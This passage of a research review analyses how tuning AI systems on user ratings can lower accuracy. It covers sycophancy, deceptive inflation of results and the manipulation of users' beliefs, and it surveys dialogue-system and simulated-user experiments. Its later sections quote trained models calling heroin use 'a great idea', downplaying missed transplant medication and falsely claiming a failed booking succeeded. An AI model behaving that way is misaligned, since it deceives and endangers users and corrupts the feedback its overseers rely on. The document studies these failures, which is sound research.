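| 3 | 6% | 79% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 39% | 61% | 0.88 |

Moderate tuning raises accuracy from 65% to 79%, but strong tuning lowers it to 39%. At first, tuning raises satisfaction mostly by making curt wrong answers less likely. Most of the probability they lose goes to the correct answer, because it is by far the most common alternative. By λ = 3, few curt answers are left, so the main way to raise satisfaction further is to replace correct answers with flattering ones.

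The covariance here is p times (0.7 − mean satisfaction), so it changes sign when mean satisfaction passes 0.7, at a λ of about 2.8. Nothing in the ratings marks that point, since satisfaction rises smoothly through it. A developer needs some separate measure of accuracy to know when to stop. (The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew may be a real case of going too far.)

The reversal also occurs without the exponential formula. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers from the starting policy and returns the one users would like best. It returns the correct answer if none of the n is flattering and at least one is not curt. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ − 0.30ⁿ, which is 83% for n = 3 and 36% for n = 20.

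A positive covariance between satisfaction and accuracy before tuning therefore does not guarantee that tuning for satisfaction will improve accuracy, because tuning changes the mix of answers over which the covariance is calculated. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) illustrates this with a traffic simulation. The reward agreed well with the real goal on ordinary driving, but the policy trained on it stopped cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do.

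But an inaccurate rating is not enough to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which does no harm because the ranking of answers stays the same. Wahi also argues that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to the danger. A policy may move far in a direction where the ratings stay accurate, or move only a little and concentrate on a fault that was already common.

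Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes that the curve of true quality can take as tuning gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, steady decline, and a fall then a rise. For a softened version of best-of-n, they derive the same condition for the turning point, a covariance of zero. Their theorem that the curve never has more than one turning point, whatever the pattern of true quality, is too strong. If the example also includes a fourth answer that is correct and delightful, with a satisfaction of 1.2 and a starting probability of one in ten thousand, accuracy still rises and then falls, to 12% at λ = 20, but it is back up to 86% by λ = 40. Few developers would tune that hard, but the example shows that a curve's direction over one range doesn't determine its direction beyond that range.

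The rule doesn't explain why users would like wrong answers better. Theorists have formally modeled three reasons: users can't see what happened, they prefer agreement, and the system can change what they think.

### When users cannot see what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a user who sees only part of what a system does. The user forms a belief about what happened from what they see, and rates the result by its average value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if the user had seen everything, so it trains the policy to produce results that look good to the user.

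One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, skipping the package is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6. A user who thinks the two explanations are equally likely will rate a log that doesn't mention the package at −3. Hiding the failure therefore leaves the user worse off by 1 but raises the rating by 2. It would lower the rating only if the user were more than five-sixths sure that a missing package meant a hidden failure.

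More suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because it creates the opposite one. In another example a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious user takes the silence to mean that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs, which the user dislikes, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of failures deceptive inflation. They prove that when RLHF on partial observations prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that RLHF rejects. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user.)

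In principle, a user who knew exactly how the policy behaves could discount its claims correctly, and their ratings would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. Tuning makes correct discounting even harder because it keeps changing the behaviour users would need to know about.

A harder limit applies when a true answer and a false one look exactly alike. For example, a coding assistant might run the tests and report that they passed, or write the same report without running them. Users can only react to what they see, so both reports get the same ratings and the same r. Tuning then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same at every λ. More ratings would only make the estimate of r more precise. The model might still be more likely to produce the honest report, but for reasons other than the feedback.

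Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let G be a list of the true values of every possible outcome, and let B be the matrix that converts those values into the value the user expects after each possible observation. Comparisons between outcomes reveal only B·G, up to a constant. If a change G′ in the values averages to zero under the user's beliefs, then B·G′ = 0, and a user whose values were G + G′ would give the same feedback. This holds even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs.

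How much this matters depends on the task. In the example with the hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant discarded error messages. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the values the user places on those two outcomes, and it is consistent with a user who loves having errors hidden. In the example with the long logs, each outcome's value has to be the sum of the rewards for its steps, which adds enough constraints to recover the values completely. Lang and colleagues tested a learner with a correct model of the user's beliefs on four small cases where the standard method had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

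### When users prefer agreement

Users sometimes see everything relevant and still prefer the wrong answer, because it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces how this preference gets from the raters into the policy. It considers prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and compares answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. For each such pair, take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is the average of the log-odds:

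B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

The standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. Under this assumption, B equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If B is positive, agreement and reward covary positively at the start of tuning, so light tuning increases agreement with false beliefs.

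A small bias in raters' preferences can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, and the starting policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41, so each unit of λ multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. The policy agrees 46% of the time at λ = 3 and 94% of the time at λ = 10.

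As with a single false correction, a confident policy changes slowly, here because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. For example, a user might suggest Sydney while the starting policy still answers Canberra 99% of the time. If satisfaction is 1.0 for Sydney and 0.7 for Canberra, Sydney's share rises to only 2.4% at λ = 3, but to 17% at λ = 10.

Even when raters usually prefer agreement, the reward learned from their choices may not favor it, because in log-odds a few decisive losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is flattery so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so light tuning would reduce agreement.

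*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured how common positive gaps are in three public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favored correction on the rest. As predicted, best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on the prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on the others.

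This experiment supports the sign of the effect better than its size. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and the reward models may have been scoring the style. All three models learned from comparisons made by people who were rating answers, and not from the reactions of a product's users. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also does the rating, as users do, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to mark down the answer that corrects it. It doesn't test the conjecture. (It also derives a correction to the reward that would stop the amplification.)

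### When the system changes the user

An answer can change what the user thinks before they rate it, but the model so far treats satisfaction as a fixed property of the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adds this possibility to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. In its model, the user's beliefs, preferences and moods form a state that determines how they rate things, and the system's actions can change that state.

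In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want it, so he rates the first item −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later item +100. Three items total +100, and for any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings always shows him the content. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple case in which the user can change once and can't change back. If the long-run average rating available after the change is higher than any available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

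A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives, since a system that plans one step at a time has no reason to change Bob now for a later reward. But it can create others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account.

Tuning on ratings of single answers has the same problem, because people rate an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to an objective in which the user, as they are at the end, judges everything that came before. Under that objective, showing Bob the content is optimal even if the system acts only once, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he rates it. Similarly, a user convinced by a wrong answer already believes it when they rate it, which raises r for persuasive errors and lowers the covariance.

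This can happen even if the user isn't gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and asks a chatbot for evidence about a hypothesis. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the hypothesis, but the user takes them for a fair sample. A user who starts out 60% sure and sees an example that seems twice as likely if the hypothesis is true becomes 75% sure, even though the chatbot would have found a supporting example either way. Each user becomes more confident in what they already thought, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. They would probably then rate a correction lower than they would have at the start, although the analysis doesn't cover ratings.

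Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of Bob should count when his preferences have changed. Each one either rewards undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. The problem is smaller for questions of fact, because Bob's conversion doesn't make the conspiracy true. Influence can also make ratings more accurate. For example, a good tutor makes students better at recognising correct answers, which raises the covariance.

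### Self-distillation and the user's latent reward

Self-distillation has no explicit reward, so it may seem to fall outside this analysis. Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the two with a proposition that the method implicitly maximises the user's latent reward, meaning how much the user values an answer, whether or not they say so. For a whole answer y, they show that the advantage, averaged over the messages o that the user might send next, is

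average of log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

They describe the assumptions as idealised:

- The user picks the next message roughly according to how much they value it as a continuation of the conversation. In symbols, p(o | x, y) is proportional to p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)).
- The value of an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages that the user would send after it.
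- The hindsight policy behaves like a Bayesian posterior. It reweights each answer by how likely that answer was to bring about the user's message, so π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

The derivation also needs p(o | x) to be the overall probability of the message across all the answers that the policy might give.

The proposition is weaker than it sounds, because Z(x, y) depends on the answer and so doesn't cancel when the method compares two answers, as normalising terms usually do. If an answer made the user happier by the same amount whatever they wrote next, r and log Z would rise together and the advantage wouldn't change. The expression on the right measures how far an answer shifts what the user is likely to write, and an answer that provokes a distinctive complaint can shift that as much as one that draws distinctive praise.

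Taken literally, the Bayesian assumption also implies that a complaint should raise the probability of the answer that provoked it. Suppose the model gives long and short answers equally often, and the earlier complaint about getting a full sentence instead of YES or NO follows half of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the complaint followed a long answer is 98%. The posterior makes the long answer more likely, whereas the real hindsight policy made it less likely, which is why the method works. Using a message as guidance is a different task from guessing which answer provoked it. The proposition is better read as an intuition about why the method should favor what users want than as a guarantee that it does.

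Even if the proposition held exactly, the method would learn the user's mistakes. The latent reward is the user's own, so a user who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney values the answer "Sydney" more highly. They may sincerely want the truth, but they would write the same messages as someone who simply wanted to hear "Sydney", so the method can't tell the two apart. The covariance rule would still apply, with the latent reward in place of the rating. In practice the error may be larger, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* concludes that models probably give a user's stated position too much weight compared with other information in the context.

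### When users can check

This theory shows that tuning on user feedback can lower accuracy, but not that it usually does. If users like every correct answer better than every wrong one, the covariance is positive at every λ, and accuracy keeps rising as λ increases. If users in the worked example saw through the flattering answer and rated it 0.2 instead of 1.0, accuracy would rise to 91% at λ = 3 and 99.8% at λ = 10.

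Tuning can favor the correct answer even if only some users check. If those who check rate the flattering answer 0.2 and the rest still rate it 1.0, its average falls below the correct answer's 0.7 once more than 37.5% of users check. Above that share, stronger tuning always improves accuracy. The threshold depends on the numbers in the example, but a careful minority can protect everyone else when the developer averages all users' ratings.

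Formal results support this reply too. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that enough comparisons fully determine the best policy if people see everything and make only random mistakes when comparing outcomes. A similar condition applies to methods that learn from the content of feedback. The self-distillation in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* relies on critiques that help the model correct a wrong first attempt on its second. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* recommends its method for mistakes that the model can recognise afterwards, such as malformed tool calls or invented arguments, and makes no claim about mistakes that the model can't diagnose in hindsight.

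Kleine Buening and colleagues' WildChat results are consistent with this theory, although the differences in accuracy are small. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges which answer is better, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Its score also rose from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge with known answers, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but the score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4. A smaller model trained on the selected conversations gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

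A real system answers some questions that users can check and some that they can't. If 90% of questions were like the version of the example in which users see through the flattery, and 10% were like the original, tuning at λ = 10 would raise overall accuracy from 65% to about 94% but lower accuracy on the questions that users can't check to 39%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to stop tuning.

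## Trials with dialogue managers, robots and network controllers

Trials of older telephone systems often measured both satisfaction and accuracy, because experimenters gave each caller a set task and could check afterwards whether the system had looked up the right information. In these systems, a policy called the dialogue manager chooses from at most a few dozen moves, such as asking an open question or confirming the caller's request. Other components recognise and produce the speech.

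### Training on task completion

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. It needed three facts from each caller: the type of activity, the town and the time of day. The designers fixed most of its behaviour by hand and used training to decide only how open its questions should be and when to confirm the speech recogniser's output. There were 42 situations with two options each, which makes about 4.4 trillion possible policies.

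To collect data, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version that chose between the options at random. From the logs, the researchers estimated P(s′ | s, a), the probability that choosing option a in situation s leads to situation s′. They then calculated the value of each option:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next situations, and the maximum is over the options available in each. The reward was zero until the call ended, then +1 if the system had searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The trained policy took whichever option had the higher Q. It opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low.

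Another 21 employees made 124 calls to the trained version. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A measure that gave partial credit did improve significantly. After each call, people also rated it good, so-so or bad, and scored four statements, such as "NJFun understood what I said", from 1 to 5. None of the five subjective measures changed significantly. The average rating fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and willingness to use the service regularly fell from 2.87 to 2.72. Very good and very bad opinions both became rarer, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

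The trial was too small to show that better accuracy leaves satisfaction unchanged. If completing the task raised a caller's rating by a full point, twelve percentage points more completions would have raised the average rating by only 0.12, and a trial with 21 test users could easily miss a change that small. NJFun also doesn't show what training on satisfaction would do to accuracy, since the reward never included the callers' judgments of "good" or "bad".

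The policy may also have suited some callers better than others. On people's first two tasks, completion fell from 66% to 55%, though not significantly, while on the other four it rose from 46% to 69%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy favoured callers who had got used to the system, because most of the training calls came from them. (Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could also explain it.)

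### Predicting satisfaction from success and costs

Satisfaction and accuracy can come apart because callers also care about how much trouble a call was. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, turned this into a formula that predicts satisfaction from task success and "dialogue costs", such as the number of turns or the number of attempts to repair a misunderstanding:

α · N(κ) − Σ w_i · N(c_i)

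κ measures how often the system ended up with the right details, scaled so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The c_i are the costs. N converts each quantity to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its average, which puts them all on the same scale. The weights α and w_i come from a linear regression on callers' answers to a satisfaction survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A confirms details with yes-or-no questions, while system B confirms them as it asks its next question. A gets more details right, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its calls average 27 repair utterances to B's 10. On a scale from 1 to 6, callers rate their satisfaction with A at 2 on average and with B at 3.5. The regression gives success a weight (α) of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so cutting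 repairs by one standard deviation increases predicted satisfaction as much as raising success by nearly two. A developer who used this formula as the reward would choose B, the less accurate system.

In some real data, too, task success matters less to user satisfaction than how smoothly the conversation goes. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) applied PARADISE to TOOT, a train-information service, and found that speech recognition quality predicted satisfaction best, followed by task success and then elapsed time. These weights may not apply to other users, however. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a formula fitted to novices could not predict experienced users' ratings.

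### Satisfaction as the reward

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) used PARADISE's predictions of user satisfaction as the reward for training ELVIS, a system for accessing email by phone. From 219 calls by human users, ELVIS learned when to take the initiative, how to read out messages and how to summarise folders. The experiment showed that a developer could train on predicted satisfaction, but its 18 test calls were too few to detect any modest loss of accuracy.

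PARADISE needs to know whether the task succeeded, and a live service usually can't tell. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, therefore took task success out of the reward and put estimated satisfaction in its place. In simulation, estimated satisfaction rose and success stayed about the same. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, repeated the comparison with a better estimator. For a call of T turns, the two rewards are

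- task success: 20 − T if the task succeeded, and −T if it didn't
- satisfaction: 5(q − 1) − T

where q is the estimated quality of the call from 1 to 5. The estimator looks for signs of trouble, such as low recogniser confidence and repeated questions, and has no information about the caller's goal. A smooth call that ended with the wrong hotel could therefore earn the full reward. The estimator learned from three experts' ratings of 200 recorded calls to a bus information line, because callers' own ratings vary so much.

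Ultes trained policies for five simulated services, such as hotel and restaurant search, at three levels of speech recognition noise. Averaged over the services, the satisfaction reward lowered success by at most one percentage point at any noise level and raised estimated quality by just under 0.2 points. Some individual results were worse. For San Francisco restaurants with moderate noise, success fell from 90% to 84% while estimated quality rose from 2.85 to 3.01. Across 30 comparisons covering both the old and the new estimator, success was significantly lower than under the task-success reward in five and significantly higher in none. Two of those five drops were only from 100% to 99%, but the pattern suggests a small real loss. The gain in quality is hard to interpret because the estimator that scored the calls also supplied the reward.

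Other studies found that training on estimated satisfaction raised task success. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) reports a large improvement from a reward based on a satisfaction estimator. In *DEUS* (2021), a system that worked well with one simulated user succeeded in only 11.1% of dialogues with another, who had different preferences. Retraining on an estimate of the second user's satisfaction raised this to 40.5%. But unsuitable replies used up this user's limited patience, so satisfaction and success were bound to rise together, because a system had to avoid annoying her to succeed at all.

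### Learning from callers' own ratings

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a dialogue policy on the ratings themselves. Paid crowd workers phoned a service with information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge, England. After each call, they answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

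In one example, the caller's task is to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller gets the phone number, thanks the system, hangs up and rates the call a success. The call fails the objective check because nobody mentioned the address. The caller's rating is arguably the better guide to how well the system did, since the system answered everything the caller asked. An assigned task only approximates what a person wants, and people forget parts of it.

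The researchers compared several sources of reward, including callers' raw ratings and only those ratings that matched the objective check, which meant discarding about 200 of every 700 calls. They also built a reward model that was trained on the ratings alongside the policy and allowed for noise in them. The system asked callers for a rating only when this model's prediction was uncertain, and needed only about 150 ratings in 850 calls. Between the 500th and 850th training calls, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with the noise-tolerant model and 87.1% with raw ratings, a significant difference. In the earlier comparison, between the 400th and 500th calls, the filtered ratings did worst, at 85.0% against 90.7% for raw ratings.

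All these figures are callers' own judgements, so they can't show which policy was most accurate. If callers don't notice when information is missing, they won't rate a policy higher for supplying it, even if the policy learned to do so from stricter ratings. The noise-tolerant model can discount a stray rating, but like any reward model, it can't correct for an oversight that most callers share.

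In *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management*, the same team (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) also trained a small neural network on filtered ratings. They first trained it to imitate recorded calls, then improved it on 200 calls in which the caller's rating matched the objective check. Reported success rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, and average quality from 3.97 to 4.04 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both measures are again callers' ratings, and with 110 test calls for each version, the gain in success is only four calls. Training with a simulated caller raised success by 1 to 8%, with the largest gains when speech recognition was poor, because the network learned to double-check what the caller wanted. This kind of filtering works only when the caller's goal is known, which is rare in live services.

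### A robot that learns from ratings

A robot's performance is easier to measure, because anyone can time it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, used a person's ratings to tune a wheeled robot that a conventional navigation program steered. The program had eight settings, such as top speed and the margin to leave around obstacles, and the learned part only chose among ready-made combinations of them. A network F predicts the rating a person would give if the robot used settings θ in its current surroundings x. The policy picks

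θ* = argmax F(x, θ)

which is the combination with the highest predicted rating. The policy doesn't plan ahead. It relies on the person to consider consequences, for example by marking the robot down for speeding towards a narrow gap.

In the physical trial, one of the researchers followed the robot for about half an hour and pressed a button whenever its driving looked bad. The system recorded a judgement twice a second and counted it as approval if the button was not pressed. The average time to get through an obstacle course fell from 143 seconds with the default settings to 75, and from 150 to 84 on a course the robot had not seen before.

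Most of that improvement didn't come from the ratings. An earlier method chose among the same combinations by matching the surroundings to places where a person had once taken over the controls, and it took 80 seconds on the first course and 86 on the second. The ratings saved perhaps five seconds more, which is within the variation between runs. The rater was also unusually good, an expert who watched closely, could see everything that mattered and was trying to reduce the travel time. A distracted user's silence would be much less informative. In simulated trials, a formula replaced the person and rated the robot by its speed towards the goal. Three levels of rating worked clearly better than two, and finer scales mostly added little.

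### Controllers that follow plain-language wishes

A user's words can also change a controller's goal without any training. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, simulated a transmitter that divides its power among eight channels. An optimiser adjusts the split to maximise

Σ w_i · I_i

where I_i is the information that channel i carries, at most 2 bits per symbol, and w_i is the channel's weight. A language model reads a wish in plain English, along with the current state of the channels, and sets the weights and the total power. It never sets the split itself, so the optimiser can enforce the power limit whatever the model writes.

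When the wish was "Maximize total throughput", the model kept the weights equal and the channels carried about 13.8 bits in total. When the wish was to minimize power while staying above 10 bits, the model cut power from 40 units to about 18, and the total settled near 10. A request to shut down the three weakest channels reduced the total to about 11 bits. That reduction is acceptable because the wish defines the goal, much as a preference for shorter paragraphs does. But Wadayama wrote all the wishes in advance, as clear instructions. A customer is more likely to complain that video calls keep freezing, and the model would then have to work out which weights to change.

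*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) simulated a satellite that shares bandwidth among 19 beams and receives commands from an operator whose aim changes between throughput, emergency response, fairness and energy saving. Each system was scored on how well the satellite met these aims. A system that used a language model to interpret the commands scored 0.52, and one that used keyword rules scored 0.57. A version that ignored the commands scored 0.53, so following them made almost no measurable difference.

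Neither controller received feedback from a real user, and few of the other trials trained directly on what people said:

| Study | Source of the training signal | Source of the success figure |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Logs of employees' calls | Logs of employees' calls |
| Ultes | Estimator based on experts' ratings | Simulation |
| *DEUS* | Estimated satisfaction of a simulated user | Simulation |
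| Su and colleagues, reward-model trial | Paid callers' ratings | Paid callers' ratings |
| Su and colleagues, neural-network trial | Paid callers' ratings that matched an objective check | Paid callers' ratings |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues, physical trial | One researcher's ratings | Travel time |
| Wadayama | None (pre-written wishes set the goal) | Simulation |
| Li | Simulated traffic and commands | Simulation |

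Of the trials in the table, only the robot trial trained on a person's ratings and then measured the result in some other way. Studies that tune a network on its customers' spoken or written complaints are hard to find.

### When the reward keeps moving

Frequent changes to a goal can do harm even if each one is sensible. Wadayama's optimiser can handle them because it just solves the new problem. The satellite uses a learned policy, which needs more training whenever the goal changes. Its reward is a weighted sum that rises with throughput and fairness and falls with outages, overflowing queues and switching. Li found that changing the weights with the traffic gave much lower throughput on unfamiliar types of traffic, although it seems reasonable to do so because a disaster zone needs different priorities from a city. Nearly constant weights gave 342 Mbps. Weights that followed the best-known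 setting for each type of traffic, changing about every 200 steps, gave only 103 Mbps, with a standard deviation of 97.

Li's explanation is about PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that trains the policy. As in REINFORCE, an action's advantage is the reward it earns minus a predicted reward. Here the prediction is V(s), the total reward expected from situation s.

In an invented example, a situation usually leads to 10 units of throughput and 2 outages. If each outage subtracts 1 unit from the reward, V is 8. An action that avoids one outage gets a reward of 9, so its advantage is +1 and training makes it more likely. Complaints about dropped connections then lead the developer to raise the penalty for each outage to 3. The better action now gets a reward of 7 and the usual one 4, but V is still 8. The better action's advantage is now −1, so training makes it less likely.

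The usual action gets −4, so if the policy tries both often enough, the better one still becomes more likely. With few samples, whichever action the policy happened to try becomes less likely. PPO also commonly uses V to estimate part of the future reward, so errors in V that differ between situations can make its updates wrong even on average. The problem goes away once V has fallen to its new level, but if the weights change again before then, V never catches up.

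The satellite results don't isolate this cause, because the weights also differed in size. The near-constant weights on the switching penalty were only 0.004 to 0.042, while the adjusted ones went as high as 0.96. A run with the adjusted values held fixed would have separated the effect of size from the effect of change. Slowing the changes should have helped if their frequency were the whole problem, but limiting them to one every 1,000 steps and phasing them in gradually lowered throughput from 83 to 35 Mbps. Li concludes that smoothing can't fix the instability, but the slower weights may also have lagged behind changes in the traffic.

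Changing the weights a few times did no harm when the changes were consistent. On familiar traffic, a small network that changed them five times in 500,000 steps reached 358 Mbps, compared with 331 Mbps for fixed weights, a difference within the variation between runs. A language model that changed them seven times reached only 192 Mbps. It did even worse on unfamiliar traffic, where the weight it gave to outages jumped between about 0.005 and 0.5.

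User feedback could change a reward in similar ways. The number of complaints rises and falls, and a language model that converts complaints into weights may give similar complaints different weights. NJFun avoided the problem by collecting all its calls first and then training once on a fixed reward. A reward that changes at first and then settles may also be acceptable, since the noise-tolerant reward model in the Cambridge restaurant trial learned alongside its policy and still did better than raw ratings. OpenClaw-RL uses the judge's votes directly as advantages, so it has no value function V to go out of date, but the judge's vote on the same answer can still change from one month to the next.

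## Training experiments with controlled feedback

Researchers who script or simulate the feedback can make it honest or misleading and compare what a policy learns.

### When the teacher knows the answer

Li, Miller and colleagues trained their question-answering bot under nearly ideal conditions. The bot read very short stories ("Mary travelled to the kitchen") and answered questions such as "Where is Mary?" A scripted teacher confirmed every right answer in words but gave a numerical reward for only half of them, chosen at random. It never rewarded a wrong answer. In each round, the bot answered a full set of questions, learned to imitate the answers that had earned a reward, and moved on to a new set.

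After one round, the bot answered 74% of test questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87%, 90%, 96%, 96% and 98% over the next five rounds. A version that imitated earlier answers whether or not they had earned a reward stayed at about 23%. Each round helps the next, since a more accurate bot earns more rewards to learn from.

A bot trained to predict the teacher's replies (forward prediction) reached 99% accuracy after one round, but fell to 30% in the fourth, once it made too few mistakes to draw many negative replies. Balancing the training data kept accuracy at about 97%.

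Li and colleagues then replaced the script with people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The questions were now about films, and people phrased them freely, which made them much harder. After training on 1,000 questions with known answers, the bot got 33.3% right. People then commented on its answers to 10,000 more questions, with remarks like "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer." Also training the bot to predict these comments raised its accuracy to 43.1%. Adding a numerical reward for every right answer raised it only to 44.1%, so most of the improvement came from the comments.

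Unlike ordinary users, the people writing the comments had the correct answer to each question in their instructions. The numerical rewards also came from the answer key. Correct answers always received higher rewards than wrong ones, so under the covariance rule, training could be expected to raise accuracy.

A few random mistakes by the teacher would probably not have changed this. Suppose half of the bot's answers are right, and the teacher rewards 50% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Five in six of the rewarded answers are then right, so imitating them still improves the bot. Feedback can make the bot worse when the teacher reliably prefers a particular kind of wrong answer.

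### Users who reward the wrong thing

Williams and colleagues built simulated users of that kind for four settings. In two of them, users want agreement. Users of a therapy chatbot are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence, and want encouragement, while users asking political questions prefer answers that match their ideology. In the third, users of the booking assistant can't see that the booking tool has failed. In the fourth, users ask for advice about a risky step they are unsure about, and the answer affects whether they take it. If they do, the simulation has them enjoy it, and they rate the rest of the conversation accordingly. Together, the settings cover the theory's three reasons why users might prefer a worse answer.

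The training loop imitates a developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects ratings and retrains:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training ignores the rest.
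4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes the first group of responses more likely and the second less likely. It resembles DPO but doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, which suits live products.
5. The updated model talks to new users, and the cycle repeats until the average rating stops rising.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. At first it behaved well nearly everywhere, except in some of the conversations about risky steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This may be partly because the thumbs ratings were relative. Even if every response in a round were honest, some would still get a thumbs-up for being slightly more indulgent than the others, and the next round would start from there.

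| Setting | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 4.30 | 8.61 | To encourage whatever harmful act tempts the user |
| Booking assistant | 2.91 | 8.28 | To conceal failed bookings |
| Advice on a risky step | 8.35 | 9.50 | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | To endorse even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained model called it "a great idea". In an advice conversation, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of their anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much.

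These failures involve judgement as much as accuracy, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the scoring for harm. The booking assistant is the clearest test of accuracy because whether a booking went through is a matter of fact.

### The assistant that hid the error

The booking conversations covered flights, hotels, restaurant tables and event tickets. In one, a simulated couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The reservation system was down, but the trained assistant told them it had "successfully booked a table" for Friday at 7:30.

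Williams and colleagues describe three ways the assistant concealed a failure. It could claim success, as it did with the couple. It could carry on as if nothing had happened and ask for more details. Or it could talk the user out of booking, for instance by dwelling on how tiring it is to read subtitles at a film festival. This last tactic became more prominent when the researchers filtered lies out of the training data.

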